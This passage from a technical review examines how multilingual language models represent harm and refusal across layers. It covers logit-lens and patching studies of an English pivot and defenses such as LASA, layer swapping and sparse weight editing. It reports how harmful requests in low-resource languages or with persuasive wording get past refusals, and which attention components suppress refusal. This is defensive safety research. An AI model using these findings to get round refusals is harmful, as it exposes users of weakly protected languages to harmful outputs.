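Latin-script text in the logit lens isn't always English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French word for "door" into Hindi, which is "दरवाज़ा" ("darwaza"). At layers 20 to 29, the logit lens intermittently showed pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters, such as "aza", before the Hindi script appeared. They avoided the tuned lens because it might have shown the final Hindi instead of these pieces.

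They then counted romanized pieces with a probability above 10% in the last ten layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and found them in six of seven languages, all but Chinese. These pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases at any layer for the first token of a word, but in as much as 20% of cases for the last token in most languages.

Romanization probably doesn't explain the English words that Wendler and colleagues found, because they looked at the first token, where romanization is rare. It is still evidence against the idea that models go only from English words to the target language. The measured frequencies of romanization are rough, because short romanized pieces are easy to match by accident and the lens can't read characters properly when the tokenizer splits them into bytes.

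Saji and colleagues also used activation patching to compare source words written in native script with the same words in Latin letters. They copied concepts from prompts in Indian languages into a prompt that asked for Italian, and the resulting probabilities were nearly identical for both scripts. The model evidently reaches much the same concept from either script, which favors shared meaning over a representation tied to particular written words.

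### Patching in a request for English

Lens readings alone can't show that an English stage affects the output. The patching experiments by Qian and Scherrer can, and they used four kinds of donor state to separate language from content:

- **Matched:** the last-token state from a successful translation of the same text.
- **Shuffled:** the state from a successful translation of a different text.
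- **Mean:** the average state over all the successful translations.
- **Mean difference:** the average successful state minus the average unsuccessful one, added to the recipient's state instead of replacing it.

Only the matched donor carries the content of the text being translated.

The main English result for Gemma-3-4B comes from 980 texts in six pairs of translation directions. Qian and Scherrer scored how closely the output matched a reference English translation in characters and words. All four donors became much more effective between layers 15 and 16, where the gain from patching rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with matched donors and from 7.8 to 28.5 with shuffled ones. Across the six pairs, 68–94% of outputs were in English.

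When both translations were into the same language, a patch couldn't change the output language, so any improvement had to come from something else. At layer 17, the matched donor improved these translations by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made them 2.4 points worse. This is good evidence that content becomes available at that layer. The reading-comprehension test supports the same timing, but its answers are the letters A to D, so the patch may have transferred a choice of letter. That would be weak evidence about the language in which the model understood the passage.

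The order was the same in all three models, at somewhat different depths:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (47% depth) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
| Specific non-English language | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |

In Llama, the switch built up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13, so language and content are less clearly separate there.

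Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as evidence that the model starts with English as its default output language and selects another later. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because the donor prompts were requests for English output. In one pair, for example, they copy a state from a Hindi-to-English prompt into a Kashmiri-to-Chinese prompt. The Hindi prompt contains five translations into English and ends with "English:". All four kinds of donor come from prompts like this, so the controls rule out an effect of content but not of the request for English.

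If every prompt produced the same English default at layer 16, the Kashmiri-to-Chinese prompt would already have it, and copying it in from another prompt would change nothing. The patch works because the two states differ, so what it transfers must include something that distinguishes a prompt for English output from one for Chinese output.

The best evidence for a default is that requests for most other languages don't transfer as early. When the donor asked for a language other than English, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24 and was less common. It reached 44% of outputs when the donor asked for Chinese and the recipient for Khmer, but only 12% for Swedish and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. If the patch transferred whatever language the donor asked for, Chinese should also transfer at layer 16. The results suggest that Gemma first determines whether to answer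 in English and only later which other language to use.

Even this distinction may not be specific to English. Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as high-resource languages in the Latin script, which apparently includes the one pair whose donor prompt specified German output. In Llama-2, Dumas and colleagues found that a request for Italian transferred several layers before the concept did. Models following translation prompts could therefore generally set the output language before the content, with English as the easiest case.

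Qian and Scherrer also ran the logit lens without any patching. When the prompt asked for a translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. This supports the idea that English is a default, since the prompt didn't ask for English output. But the source text and the examples contained English, and the measurement relies on the logit lens, whose reliability is in dispute. A cleaner test would use prompts that contain no English and ask for no particular language, then check whether patching their layer 16 state into other prompts pushes those prompts toward English.

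Patching also shows what a state can cause, which isn't always what the model normally relies on. *MicroLens* (2026) added a word's logit-lens direction to the last token's state. At the most effective layer, between 7 and 9, the model gave that word as its top prediction every time, because the addition passed through the residual stream almost unchanged. An added English direction could reach the output in the same way, without later layers using it as an intermediate step.

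The switch to English doesn't seem to correspond to a few identifiable features. In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce it with sparse-autoencoder features for the relevant languages, but the output stayed at its usual 0–5% English. With the full donor states, it was 76–97% English. The autoencoders reconstructed Gemma's states well, so poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain the difference. Studies that use autoencoders to look for language features, including Upadhyaya and Sikdar's work on safety, could therefore miss this part of how a model chooses its language.

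### Which kind of pivot fits which models

The lexical pivot has the least support. Models favor Japanese after training on more Japanese, and Dumas and colleagues found that a model benefits from averaging the same concept over five languages. Neither should happen if a model had to convert everything into English words. Llama-2 may still sometimes pass through particular English words, since no experiment rules that out.

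An English-biased concept space is the best description of models trained mostly on English, such as Llama-2 and probably Llama-3.1 and Gemma. The logit lens favors English in these models, and the language clouds showed some English in Llama-2 without using the vocabulary. The steering results in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* also support this description and don't depend on reading out words. Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments show that English has a special role in choosing the output language, but not that the content itself is in an English-like form.

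In models trained on other mixes of languages, the bias follows the training languages. Swallow and LLM-jp lean toward both English and Japanese, and Aya-23 leans toward English less than Llama does. Apertus shows little evidence of an English pivot. Its concepts may be close to language-neutral, although its internal states sometimes resemble those of an unrelated language more than those of the prompt's language.

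These conclusions are least certain for the languages in which refusals fail most often. Bayazit and colleagues left out languages with very little training text, and most of the other experiments used languages that the models handle fairly well. An English bias in how Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese is only indirect evidence about how a chat model represents a harmful request in Yoruba.

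## Do harm recognition and refusal come before, during or after the middle band?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then produce a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan traced both steps in Sarvam-30B and found that recognition happens in the middle band, while the refusal forms in later layers, which differ more between languages. Measurements of Llama-3.1-8B broadly fit this order, but they come from studies that used different tokens and criteria.

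### Recognition and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues separated harm recognition from refusal by reading the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, the formatting marks that follow the instruction. They chose these tokens because models refused much less often without the marks, even though a model has read the whole instruction before it reaches the marks.

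Models usually refuse harmful instructions and answer harmless ones, so the exceptions help separate harm recognition from refusal. At the last instruction token, the representations of harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to those of harmful instructions it refused than to those of harmless ones. At the end of the template, they were closer to those of harmless instructions that the model answered. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The representation at the last instruction token therefore seems to reflect what the instruction asks for, while the one at the end of the template seems to reflect whether the model will refuse.

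A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. They also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its representation of harm. In Qwen2, a detector based on that representation was 75% accurate on harmful requests whose persuasive wording had gotten past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

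These results separate harm recognition from refusal by token, but not by layer. Token order still constrains layer order, because attention passes information only to later tokens and only from one layer to the next. If the last instruction token first carries a harm signal after layer 10, the signal can't reach the template tokens before layer 11. A refusal that depends on that signal must begin at a deeper layer than recognition.

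The last instruction token is also a risky place to look for harm recognition. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of this token explained how high a prompt scored along the harm direction. In that paper's prompts, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction that reflected such a difference would also group answered and refused harmful instructions together, whether or not the model represented their content as harmful.

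In the steering test by Zhao and colleagues, adding the harm direction made the model call harmless requests harmful, and subtracting it made the model call harmful requests harmless. These results are harder to explain if the direction only recorded how a sentence ends.

### Harm is readable at most depths

Harm recognition doesn't seem to be confined to the middle band, because harmful and harmless prompts can also be told apart in earlier and later layers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, plotted the states of English and Swahili prompts at several depths in Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers and near the output, the two languages form separate groups, with a visible boundary between harmful and harmless prompts inside each group. In the middle layers, harmful prompts from both languages cluster together, and so do harmless ones.

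Harm can therefore be detected before the middle band, but in a form specific to each language. This early signal may require little understanding, because some words are more common in harmful prompts.

The harm signal also continues after the middle band. Mohammad, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found that the scores of harmful prompts along a harm direction rise steadily with depth, while those of benign prompts stay flat or fluctuate. Mohammad interprets this as evidence that the model infers a prompt's intent gradually. But some of the rise could come from the hidden-state vectors getting longer. If the harm component is always a tenth of the vector's length, the score rises from 1 to 5 as the length grows from 10 to 50. Mohammad also measured the score at the last token, where the upcoming refusal may add to it.

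Models seem to learn to recognize some harm before safety training. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports that directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model modestly, while directions from any stage after pretraining worked much better. If this holds for multilingual models, pretraining on multilingual text could produce harm recognition that is shared across languages, and English safety training would mainly have to connect that recognition to refusal.

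Since harm is readable at so many depths, finding it at a given layer doesn't show that the model uses it there. Steering gives better evidence of where the model uses it.

### Recognition in the middle of Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but the first of its 19 layers, the feed-forward part consists of 128 smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through six of them. It also writes out its reasoning before it answers.

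Kompella and Mahajan used 100 pairs of prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Each pair has a malicious request and a closely matched benign one, which makes it less likely that a harm direction reflects topic or length.

Harm becomes detectable in the middle band, around layer 11, where the language classifier was least accurate and the harm directions of the six languages were nearly parallel. A harm classifier was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English, so the model represents harm somewhat more clearly in that language.

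The harm score separates refused from answered requests best at layer 9, where the two averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random refused request would score higher than a random answered one about 75% of the time. The score is therefore related to refusal but leaves a lot of it unexplained.

To find out where the model uses it, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at one layer every time the model generated a token. They tested this on harmful requests that the model had previously answered:

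| Layer of steering | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests now refused | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The 65% from the main steering experiment also comes from layer 10. Its 95% interval is 50–78%, so the differences among layers 5, 8 and 10 may be noise, but the drop after layer 10 is much larger.

An added vector stays in the residual stream and is available to every later layer, so success at layer 5 doesn't mean that refusal is determined there. The weaker effect at layer 14 is more informative because it suggests that most of the layers that use the harm signal have already run. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that whether the model refuses or answers is determined at around layers 11 to 12, where language identity is weakest.

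The drop may be exaggerated because the added vector was the same size at every depth. If hidden states grow longer in later layers, that vector is smaller relative to the state at layer 14 than at layer 5.

### The refusal after the band

Kompella and Mahajan computed a refusal direction from refused and answered requests. Its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. It stays nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with cosines at layer 11 ranging from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

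They take this as evidence that late layers write the refusal in a part of the residual stream separate from harm detection. The growth in length is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because they also note that states at layer 18 are unusually long. Steering along this direction produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts, so the direction may reflect that the model is writing a refusal without causing it.

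The two directions are nearly at right angles in Sarvam-30B, but Chua and colleagues found a closer match around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in method could explain much of this contrast. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at two different tokens. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so any difference in style between the datasets could affect both directions and make them more similar. In Sarvam-30B, one direction came from matched prompts and the other from the model's behavior.

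#### One step or many

If the model read off a refusal directly from the harm signal, adding the signal once should make refusal words more likely at the output. Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 for a single pass through the network and followed the log-probability of refusal words with the logit lens:

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

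An increase of 1.70 makes a word about 5.5 times as likely. By the output, however, refusal words were less likely than they were without steering. The harm direction produced refusals only when the researchers re-added it for each new token, so they argue that the decision happens gradually as the model writes.

This is plausible for a model that reasons in writing, but the single-pass test is weak. Even without steering, refusal words had a log-probability of −38 at the output, which means their probability was effectively zero. A model about to write a line of reasoning is unlikely to start with "Sorry", whether or not it has recognized harm.

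#### Experts that differ by language

Kompella and Mahajan tested whether languages share the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal by comparing which experts the model used. For each language, they picked the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language at layer 11, but zero to two at layer 18. The average Jaccard overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.03. Two random sets of ten experts out of 128 would have an overlap of about 0.04, so the layer 18 sets are no more alike than chance.

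Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this divergence could explain why refusals fail in one language and not another. If English safety training strengthened experts that Tamil requests never reach, it would help little in Tamil even if the two languages shared a harm direction, and the failure would occur after the middle band.

The overlap alone can't establish this. If harm had little influence on which experts were chosen at layer 18, the top ten would be mostly noise, and even two random halves of the English prompts might give different sets. Some routing is still shared at that depth, since experts that track the category of harm overlap at 0.12, about three times the chance level.

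#### Components for and against refusal

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, one can split the score of a refusal word into contributions from individual layers. If $u$ is the word's row in the unembedding, then, ignoring the final rescaling,

$$u \cdot h_{\text{final}} = u \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} u \cdot F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

This measure counts only what a layer adds directly and misses its influence on later layers, so Kompella and Mahajan also estimated each component's total effect from how sensitive the refusal score is to that component's output.

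Both methods show large effects in the last layer, where the experts promote refusal (+2.5 directly and +9.5 in total) and attention suppresses it (−2.0 and −8.9). The results differ for the experts in layer 17, which have the largest negative direct contribution (−3.0) but almost no total effect.

Halving the output of the last layer's attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless requests. The paper compares this to releasing a brake. The comparison is imperfect, because reducing the output to a quarter restored fewer refusals (37%) and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the experts, rather than reducing attention, damaged the model's writing.

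Steering at layer 10 and damping attention at layer 18 both restore many refusals, so a repair that works at one depth doesn't show that the original failure happened there.

#### A second model

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. It answered 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. The overlap between different languages' harm-related experts again peaked in the middle of the network and fell to chance by the output. Experts in the last layer, layer 47, again pushed toward refusal, and attention at layer 40 pushed against it just as strongly.

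Other findings carried over less well. Amplifying the experts raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the output broke down. Kompella and Mahajan describe the right angle between harm and refusal as specific to the model. They used Qwen without written reasoning, so those results don't test their claim that refusal builds up over many tokens. Among other limits, they acknowledge that they relied on a language model to label refusals and used only six requests in one of the amplification tests.

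### Why English words in the band don't settle the question

In Sarvam-30B, the logit lens shows English safety words by layer 9, the depth where the harm score best separates refused from answered requests. This looks like strong support for the English-pivot hypothesis.

There is a simpler explanation for the English words, however. Sarvam-30B reasons mostly in English even when the request is in Hindi or Tamil, and plain Latin characters make up 90–95% of that reasoning. The lens shows which words a state makes likely, so we should expect English words when the model is about to write English. They may reflect only its next word, not how it understood the request.

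Refusal could still depend on English through the model's written reasoning. If the model writes in English that a request is harmful before deciding whether to refuse, English safety training could influence the decision through that text. The pivot would then be in the written text instead of the middle-layer states. Having the model reason in Hindi and checking whether it still refuses would help distinguish these two kinds of pivot.

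Even in a model without written reasoning, English words and refusal can arise from the same state independently. Suppose the first coordinate of a state measures harm and the second its lean toward English. The vocabulary has an English word for "harmful" at (2, 1) and a Hindi one at (2, −1). A Hindi request produces the state (4, 0.5), so the lens gives the English word 73%. Now consider two possible models:

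- Model A refuses when the harm coordinate exceeds 5.
- Model B refuses when the sum of the two coordinates exceeds 5.

Both models answer this request, Model A with a score of 4 and Model B with a score of 4.5. If we add (0, 1) to the state, the lens gives the English word 95% in both models. Model A still scores 4 and answers, but Model B now scores 5.5 and refuses. Only Model B's decision depends on English, yet the two models have the same lens readings as each other both before and after the change.

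The relevant experiment is therefore to change the model's internal lean toward English while holding the harm signal constant, then count refusals. It would need a random vector of the same size as a control, and harmless requests to check that the model hasn't started refusing everything. Lim and colleagues made a similar shift toward English for exam questions, but measured accuracy, not refusals.

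### Eight measurements of Llama-3.1-8B

Researchers have located several of the relevant signals in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Some used the base model, which has no chat or safety training, and others used the Instruct version.

| Signal | Layer | Version | Token | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions most alike across languages (Wang and colleagues) | about 12 | Instruct | template markers | cosine between languages |
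| Harm and refusal directions most alike (Chua and colleagues) | about 12 | Instruct | last of the instruction and last of the template | cosine between the two directions |
| Switch to English (Qian and Scherrer) | 13, building up from 10 | base | last of the prompt | a patched state changes the output to English |
| Content becomes available (Qian and Scherrer) | 14 | base | last of the prompt | a state from the same text helps more than one from another text |
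| Meaning most dominant over language (Yang and colleagues) | 14 | Instruct | the definition names no token | silhouette score by meaning minus the score by language |
| English safety features (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | 19 for harm, 23 for harmless | Instruct | last of the prompt | mutual information with the answer's label |
| Specific non-English output language (Qian and Scherrer) | 24 | base | last of the prompt | a patched state changes the output to that language |
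| Safety features in seven other languages (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | mostly 26–31 | Instruct | last of the prompt | mutual information with the answer's label |

The measurements in the table aren't precise enough to show that the model starts to refuse at layer 12, then switches to English at 13 and then reaches shared meaning at 14. Upadhyaya and Sikdar number the layers from 0 and Yang and colleagues from 1, so a gap of one layer may be only a difference in numbering. Each entry is also the peak or onset of something that extends over several layers.

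Comparing refusal with the English switch matters most for the English-pivot hypothesis, but this comparison is also the least fair, because Qian and Scherrer patched translation prompts that named an output language, while Wang and colleagues used chat requests that didn't. The difference between the base and Instruct versions may matter less, since Bayazit and colleagues found that instruction tuning had little effect on the English signal in two other models.

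The position of the English signal also depends on the method. The strong logit-lens readings that Bayazit and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B correspond to roughly layers 16 to 24. The English signal therefore appears just after the refusal peak with one method and lasts well beyond it with another.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements of refusal and the middle band both come from the Instruct version and from prompts in several languages, so it is fair to say that they fall close together. The refusal peak partly reflects Wang and colleagues' choice of layer, but they chose that layer because removing the direction found there reduced refusals most. Aziz and colleagues similarly found the largest effect at layer 10. Control over refusal thus seems to begin in the band or slightly before its center, which is earlier than one would expect if refusal came entirely after the band.

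The directions near layer 12 and the features in layers 19 to 31 come from the same version, and Wang and colleagues also examined the last token of the prompt. But Wang and colleagues looked for directions that change refusals, whereas Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for features that predict them. The two findings are compatible because a signal at layer 12 can set off a refusal that is easiest to detect at layer 30. This order resembles the one in Sarvam-30B, where steering loses most of its effect after layer 12 and the last layer has the most direct influence on refusal words.

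**English and other languages.** Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the same version, token and criterion for all eight languages, so their peaks are comparable with one another. Harm features peak at layer 19 in English and at layers 26 to 31 in every other language. This could be because Llama-3.1-8B settles on an answer in fewer layers in English, but harmless features don't show the same pattern. They peak at layer 23 in English, layer 18 in German and layer 14 in Vietnamese.

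## Do safety methods work better at one depth than another?

If Llama-3.1-8B controls refusal in or just before the middle band, safety methods that act there should carry over to new languages better than methods that act near the input or the output. Researchers have tried methods at all of these depths, and several greatly reduce harmful answers in languages such as Swahili. However, a method's success at a given layer does not show that the model's own safety behavior sits there.

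### What success at a layer can show

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a change at one depth can make up for a shortfall at another. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score reaches 6. An English request gets 2 points from layer 8 and 5 from layer 20, while the same request in Swahili gets 2 from layer 8 and only 1 from layer 20. The Swahili failure arises at layer 20, but a method that adds 4 points at layer 8 fixes it by raising the total from 3 to 7.

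In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of mismatch for factual knowledge. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the internal states from a run without noise, a few layers at a time. The fact appears to be stored in the layers where this brings the answer back. They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model state something false instead.

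Edits worked better in some layers than in others, almost regardless of where the fact appeared to be. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between edit success and the fact's apparent location was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%.

When a safety method works at a layer, either the layer holds usable information about harm or later layers respond to a change there. To learn whether depth itself matters, researchers have to vary the layer while keeping the model, data and rest of the method the same.

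### Translating the request first

The earliest way to intervene is to translate the text into English before the model processes it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one by Bell and colleagues on detecting toxic text. Bell and colleagues found that translating text into English and then classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

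The review also cites evidence that composite harms often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, add that translation slows the system down and that its errors affect every later step.

These results concern separate classifiers. For a chat model, the English-pivot hypothesis predicts that if a request in Javanese fails to trigger a refusal because its content doesn't reach an English-like form, asking the same thing in English should restore the refusal. The language required for the answer shouldn't matter.

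Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, tested this with MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They varied the language of the prompt and the language that the model had to answer in. The compliance rates for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together were:

| Prompt | Answer | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| low-resource language | same language | 18.79% | 28.04% |
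| English | low-resource language | 13.00% | 27.10% |
| low-resource language | English | 2.89% | 4.05% |

Putting the request in English removed less than a third of the failures in Llama-3-8B and almost none in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Asking for the answer in English removed about 85% in both models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the models were weakly trained to refuse in these languages, not that they fail to detect harmful intent. The small effect of English requests is hard to reconcile with the simple pivot hypothesis, because an English request needs no conversion into an English-like form.

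Their filter probably exaggerates the difference, though. They kept only prompts for which the model used the requested language in all three conditions. A model that refuses in English when told to answer in Javanese breaks that rule, so the filter would have discarded some refusals from the first two rows but not from the third.

### Reading harm in the middle band

LASA, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, takes its information about harm from the middle of the network. It starts by choosing a layer. The researchers translate a set of requests into several languages, record the states at every layer and group them in two ways, once by request and once by language. They then compute the silhouette score $S$ for each grouping, measuring each state's distance to its own group against its distance to the nearest other group. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where grouping by request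 wins by the largest margin:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[S_\ell(\text{by request}) - S_\ell(\text{by language})\right]$$

Suppose one request has the state (0, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Swahili, and another has (4, 0) and (4, 1). Each state is 1 away from its translation and, on average, about 4.06 away from the other request's states. Grouping by request therefore scores (4.06 − 1)/4.06 = 0.75. Grouping by language scores −0.36, because each state is closer, on average, to the other language's group than to its own. The margin is 0.75 − (−0.36) = 1.11. In a layer where language separated the states by 4 and request separated them by 1, the margin would be −1.11.

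In seven models, the bottleneck fell between 44% of the way through the network (layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and 68% (layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). Researchers don't use safety data to choose the layer, so they can select it before they know which layer works best for safety.

Yang and colleagues then freeze the model and train a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the bottleneck state. Finally, they train the model to use the classifier's prediction, with KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. All the training data are in English, Chinese and Korean.

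When LASA's classifier detects harm at layer 14, LASA adds an English sentence telling the model to refuse in the user's language, and the model receives this sentence before it responds. The verdict therefore affects the response through text that passes through every layer, rather than re-entering the network at the bottleneck. LASA would work even if the model's own refusals began elsewhere. Although the method is designed around language-neutral meaning, it includes an explicit English step.

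The results below are compliance rates averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

| Model | Language | Original | KTO alone | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | average of ten | 24.7% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 52.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 52.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average of ten | 18.8% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
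| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 71.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali | 39.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% |

Most of LASA's main result, the fall from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, comes from ordinary KTO training. The classifier matters far more for Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B. On MultiJail alone, the other training methods left compliance at around 50%, while LASA brought it down to 13%. However, automatic judging is least reliable in Swahili. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with human raters on 80% of the Swahili answers they checked, compared with at least 95% in every other language.

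A classifier that has never seen Swahili safety data can evidently recognize harm in Swahili from a middle layer. How well it does so depends on how well the model knows the language. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on Swahili with the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

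$$\text{harm accuracy} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\times\,\text{exam accuracy}}\right)$$

With invented values of $c = 0.9$, $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, raising the exam score from 25% to 50% lifts harm accuracy from 64% to 83%, while going from 50% to 75% adds only another 5 points. The curve fits the real data very closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), but it has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models, so the fit is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests. The fits for Thai and for Qwen3 models are somewhat looser, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.90.

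The curve suggests that a model needs a general understanding of a language to recognize harm in it. It doesn't show whether that understanding has to be English-like, because larger models' understanding probably becomes both better and more English-like.

Some harms may not be readable this early. Yang and colleagues also tested requests written in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the original wording, LASA cut compliance from 29% to 3%. When the model had to infer the meaning in several steps, LASA cut it only from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, an ordinary training method, cut it to 4%.

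Aziz and colleagues also read harm from the middle layers, but they act on the residual stream directly. They add a shared harm direction when their classifier detects harm and remove it otherwise. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Across three models and six low-resource languages, selectivity averaged 54.5 points with their method, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two existing steering methods. The methods differ in more than depth, so the gap is weak evidence about where to intervene.

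In a more telling test, the researchers adapted the classifier with a few examples from one low-resource language, then tested it on others. In Gemma-2-9B, its F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, was 0.908 on the other languages and 0.912 on the language used for adaptation. Low-resource languages evidently all need much the same adjustment in this model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment was more specific to each language, with scores of 0.628 on the other languages and 0.804 on the one used for adaptation.

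### Moving English safety weights into other models

Other methods change the model's weights. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) combines layers from two fine-tuned copies of a model without further training. One copy is fine-tuned on 2,000 English safety examples, and the other on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. The instruction tuning often makes the second copy less safe than the original model.

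An earlier version of layer swapping uses fixed boundaries. For Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom eight and top four layers come from the language model, and the 20 layers between them come from the English safety model. The reasoning is that the outer layers convert text into meaning and back, while the middle layers hold behavior that doesn't depend on the language.

Shin and Hwang let the weights decide instead. For each layer, they compare its share of the total change in each copy:

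$$d_\ell = \frac{n_\ell^{\text{safe}}}{\sum_k n_k^{\text{safe}}} - \frac{n_\ell^{\text{lang}}}{\sum_k n_k^{\text{lang}}}, \qquad n_\ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta W_\ell$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's weights $W_\ell$. If a layer accounts for 4% of the safety model's change and 3% of the language model's, $d_\ell$ is 0.01. This is above the threshold of 0.001, so the combined model uses the safety model's version of that layer. If $d_\ell$ is below −0.001, it uses the language model's version, and for values in between it uses the average of the two.

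In Llama-3.1-8B, safety training did change the middle layers relatively more, and language training the outer ones. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3-8B. On MultiJail, Qwen3Guard, the more accurate of two automatic judges, rated these shares of answers unsafe:

| Model | Language | Original | Language model | English safety model | Layer-wise swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
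| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 16.6% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 11.0% | 40.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bengali | 17.0% | 20.1% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swahili | 27.2% | 27.9% | 31.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Telugu | 33.5% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

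Even without swapping, the English safety model is about as safe as the combined model or safer. Swapping is mainly useful for adding safety to a model specialized in another language. The table is better evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages by itself, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, than that the middle layers are the right ones to swap.

This result doesn't carry over to Swahili in Qwen3-8B, where the two judges also disagree widely. One rated 27.2% of the original model's Swahili answers unsafe, while the other rated 72.9% unsafe.

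Liang and colleagues make a much smaller change. They look for safety neurons, units in the feed-forward layers whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests. Multiplying the activity of the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but unevenly. Their method, sparse weight editing, therefore adjusts the weights so that harmful requests in other languages produce the English pattern of activity. With $X_{\text{harm}}$ and $X_{\text{safe}}$ as the inputs to these neurons for harmful and harmless requests, and $D$ as the gap between the English pattern and the current one, they solve

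$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The first term reduces the gap, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the weight change small. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 and a harmful request gives it an input of 2. Its activity is then 2, while the English activity is 6, and raising the weight by 2 would close the gap. If a harmless request gives an input of 1, and we set $\gamma = 4$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best increase is 1. This raises the harmful request's activity from 2 to 4 and the harmless one's from 1 to 2.

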